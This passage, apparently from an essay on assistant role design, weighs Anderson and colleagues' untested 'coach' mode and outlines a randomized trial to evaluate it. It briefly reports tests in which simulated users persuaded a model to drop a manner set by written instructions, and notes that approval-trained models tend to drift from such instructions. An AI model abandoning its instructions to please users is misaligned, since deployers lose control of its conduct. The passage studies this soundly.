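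Another objection is that a company could offer these roles through menus and written instructions, without changing how it trains the model. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval would still tend to depart from such instructions. The tests by Kirk and colleagues give this some support, since simulated users easily persuaded a model to drop a manner it had been given only through written instructions. However, those tests concerned warmth, and none of the simulated users was trying to avoid writing a report.

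Anderson and colleagues propose the mode but don't test it. A trial would have to assign the roles at random, because people who choose a coach may already be better at keeping to their plans. Researchers could ask users the morning after a conversation which role they wish the assistant had taken. They would also need to ask people who had used the other roles, in case the coach had persuaded its own users to approve of it.
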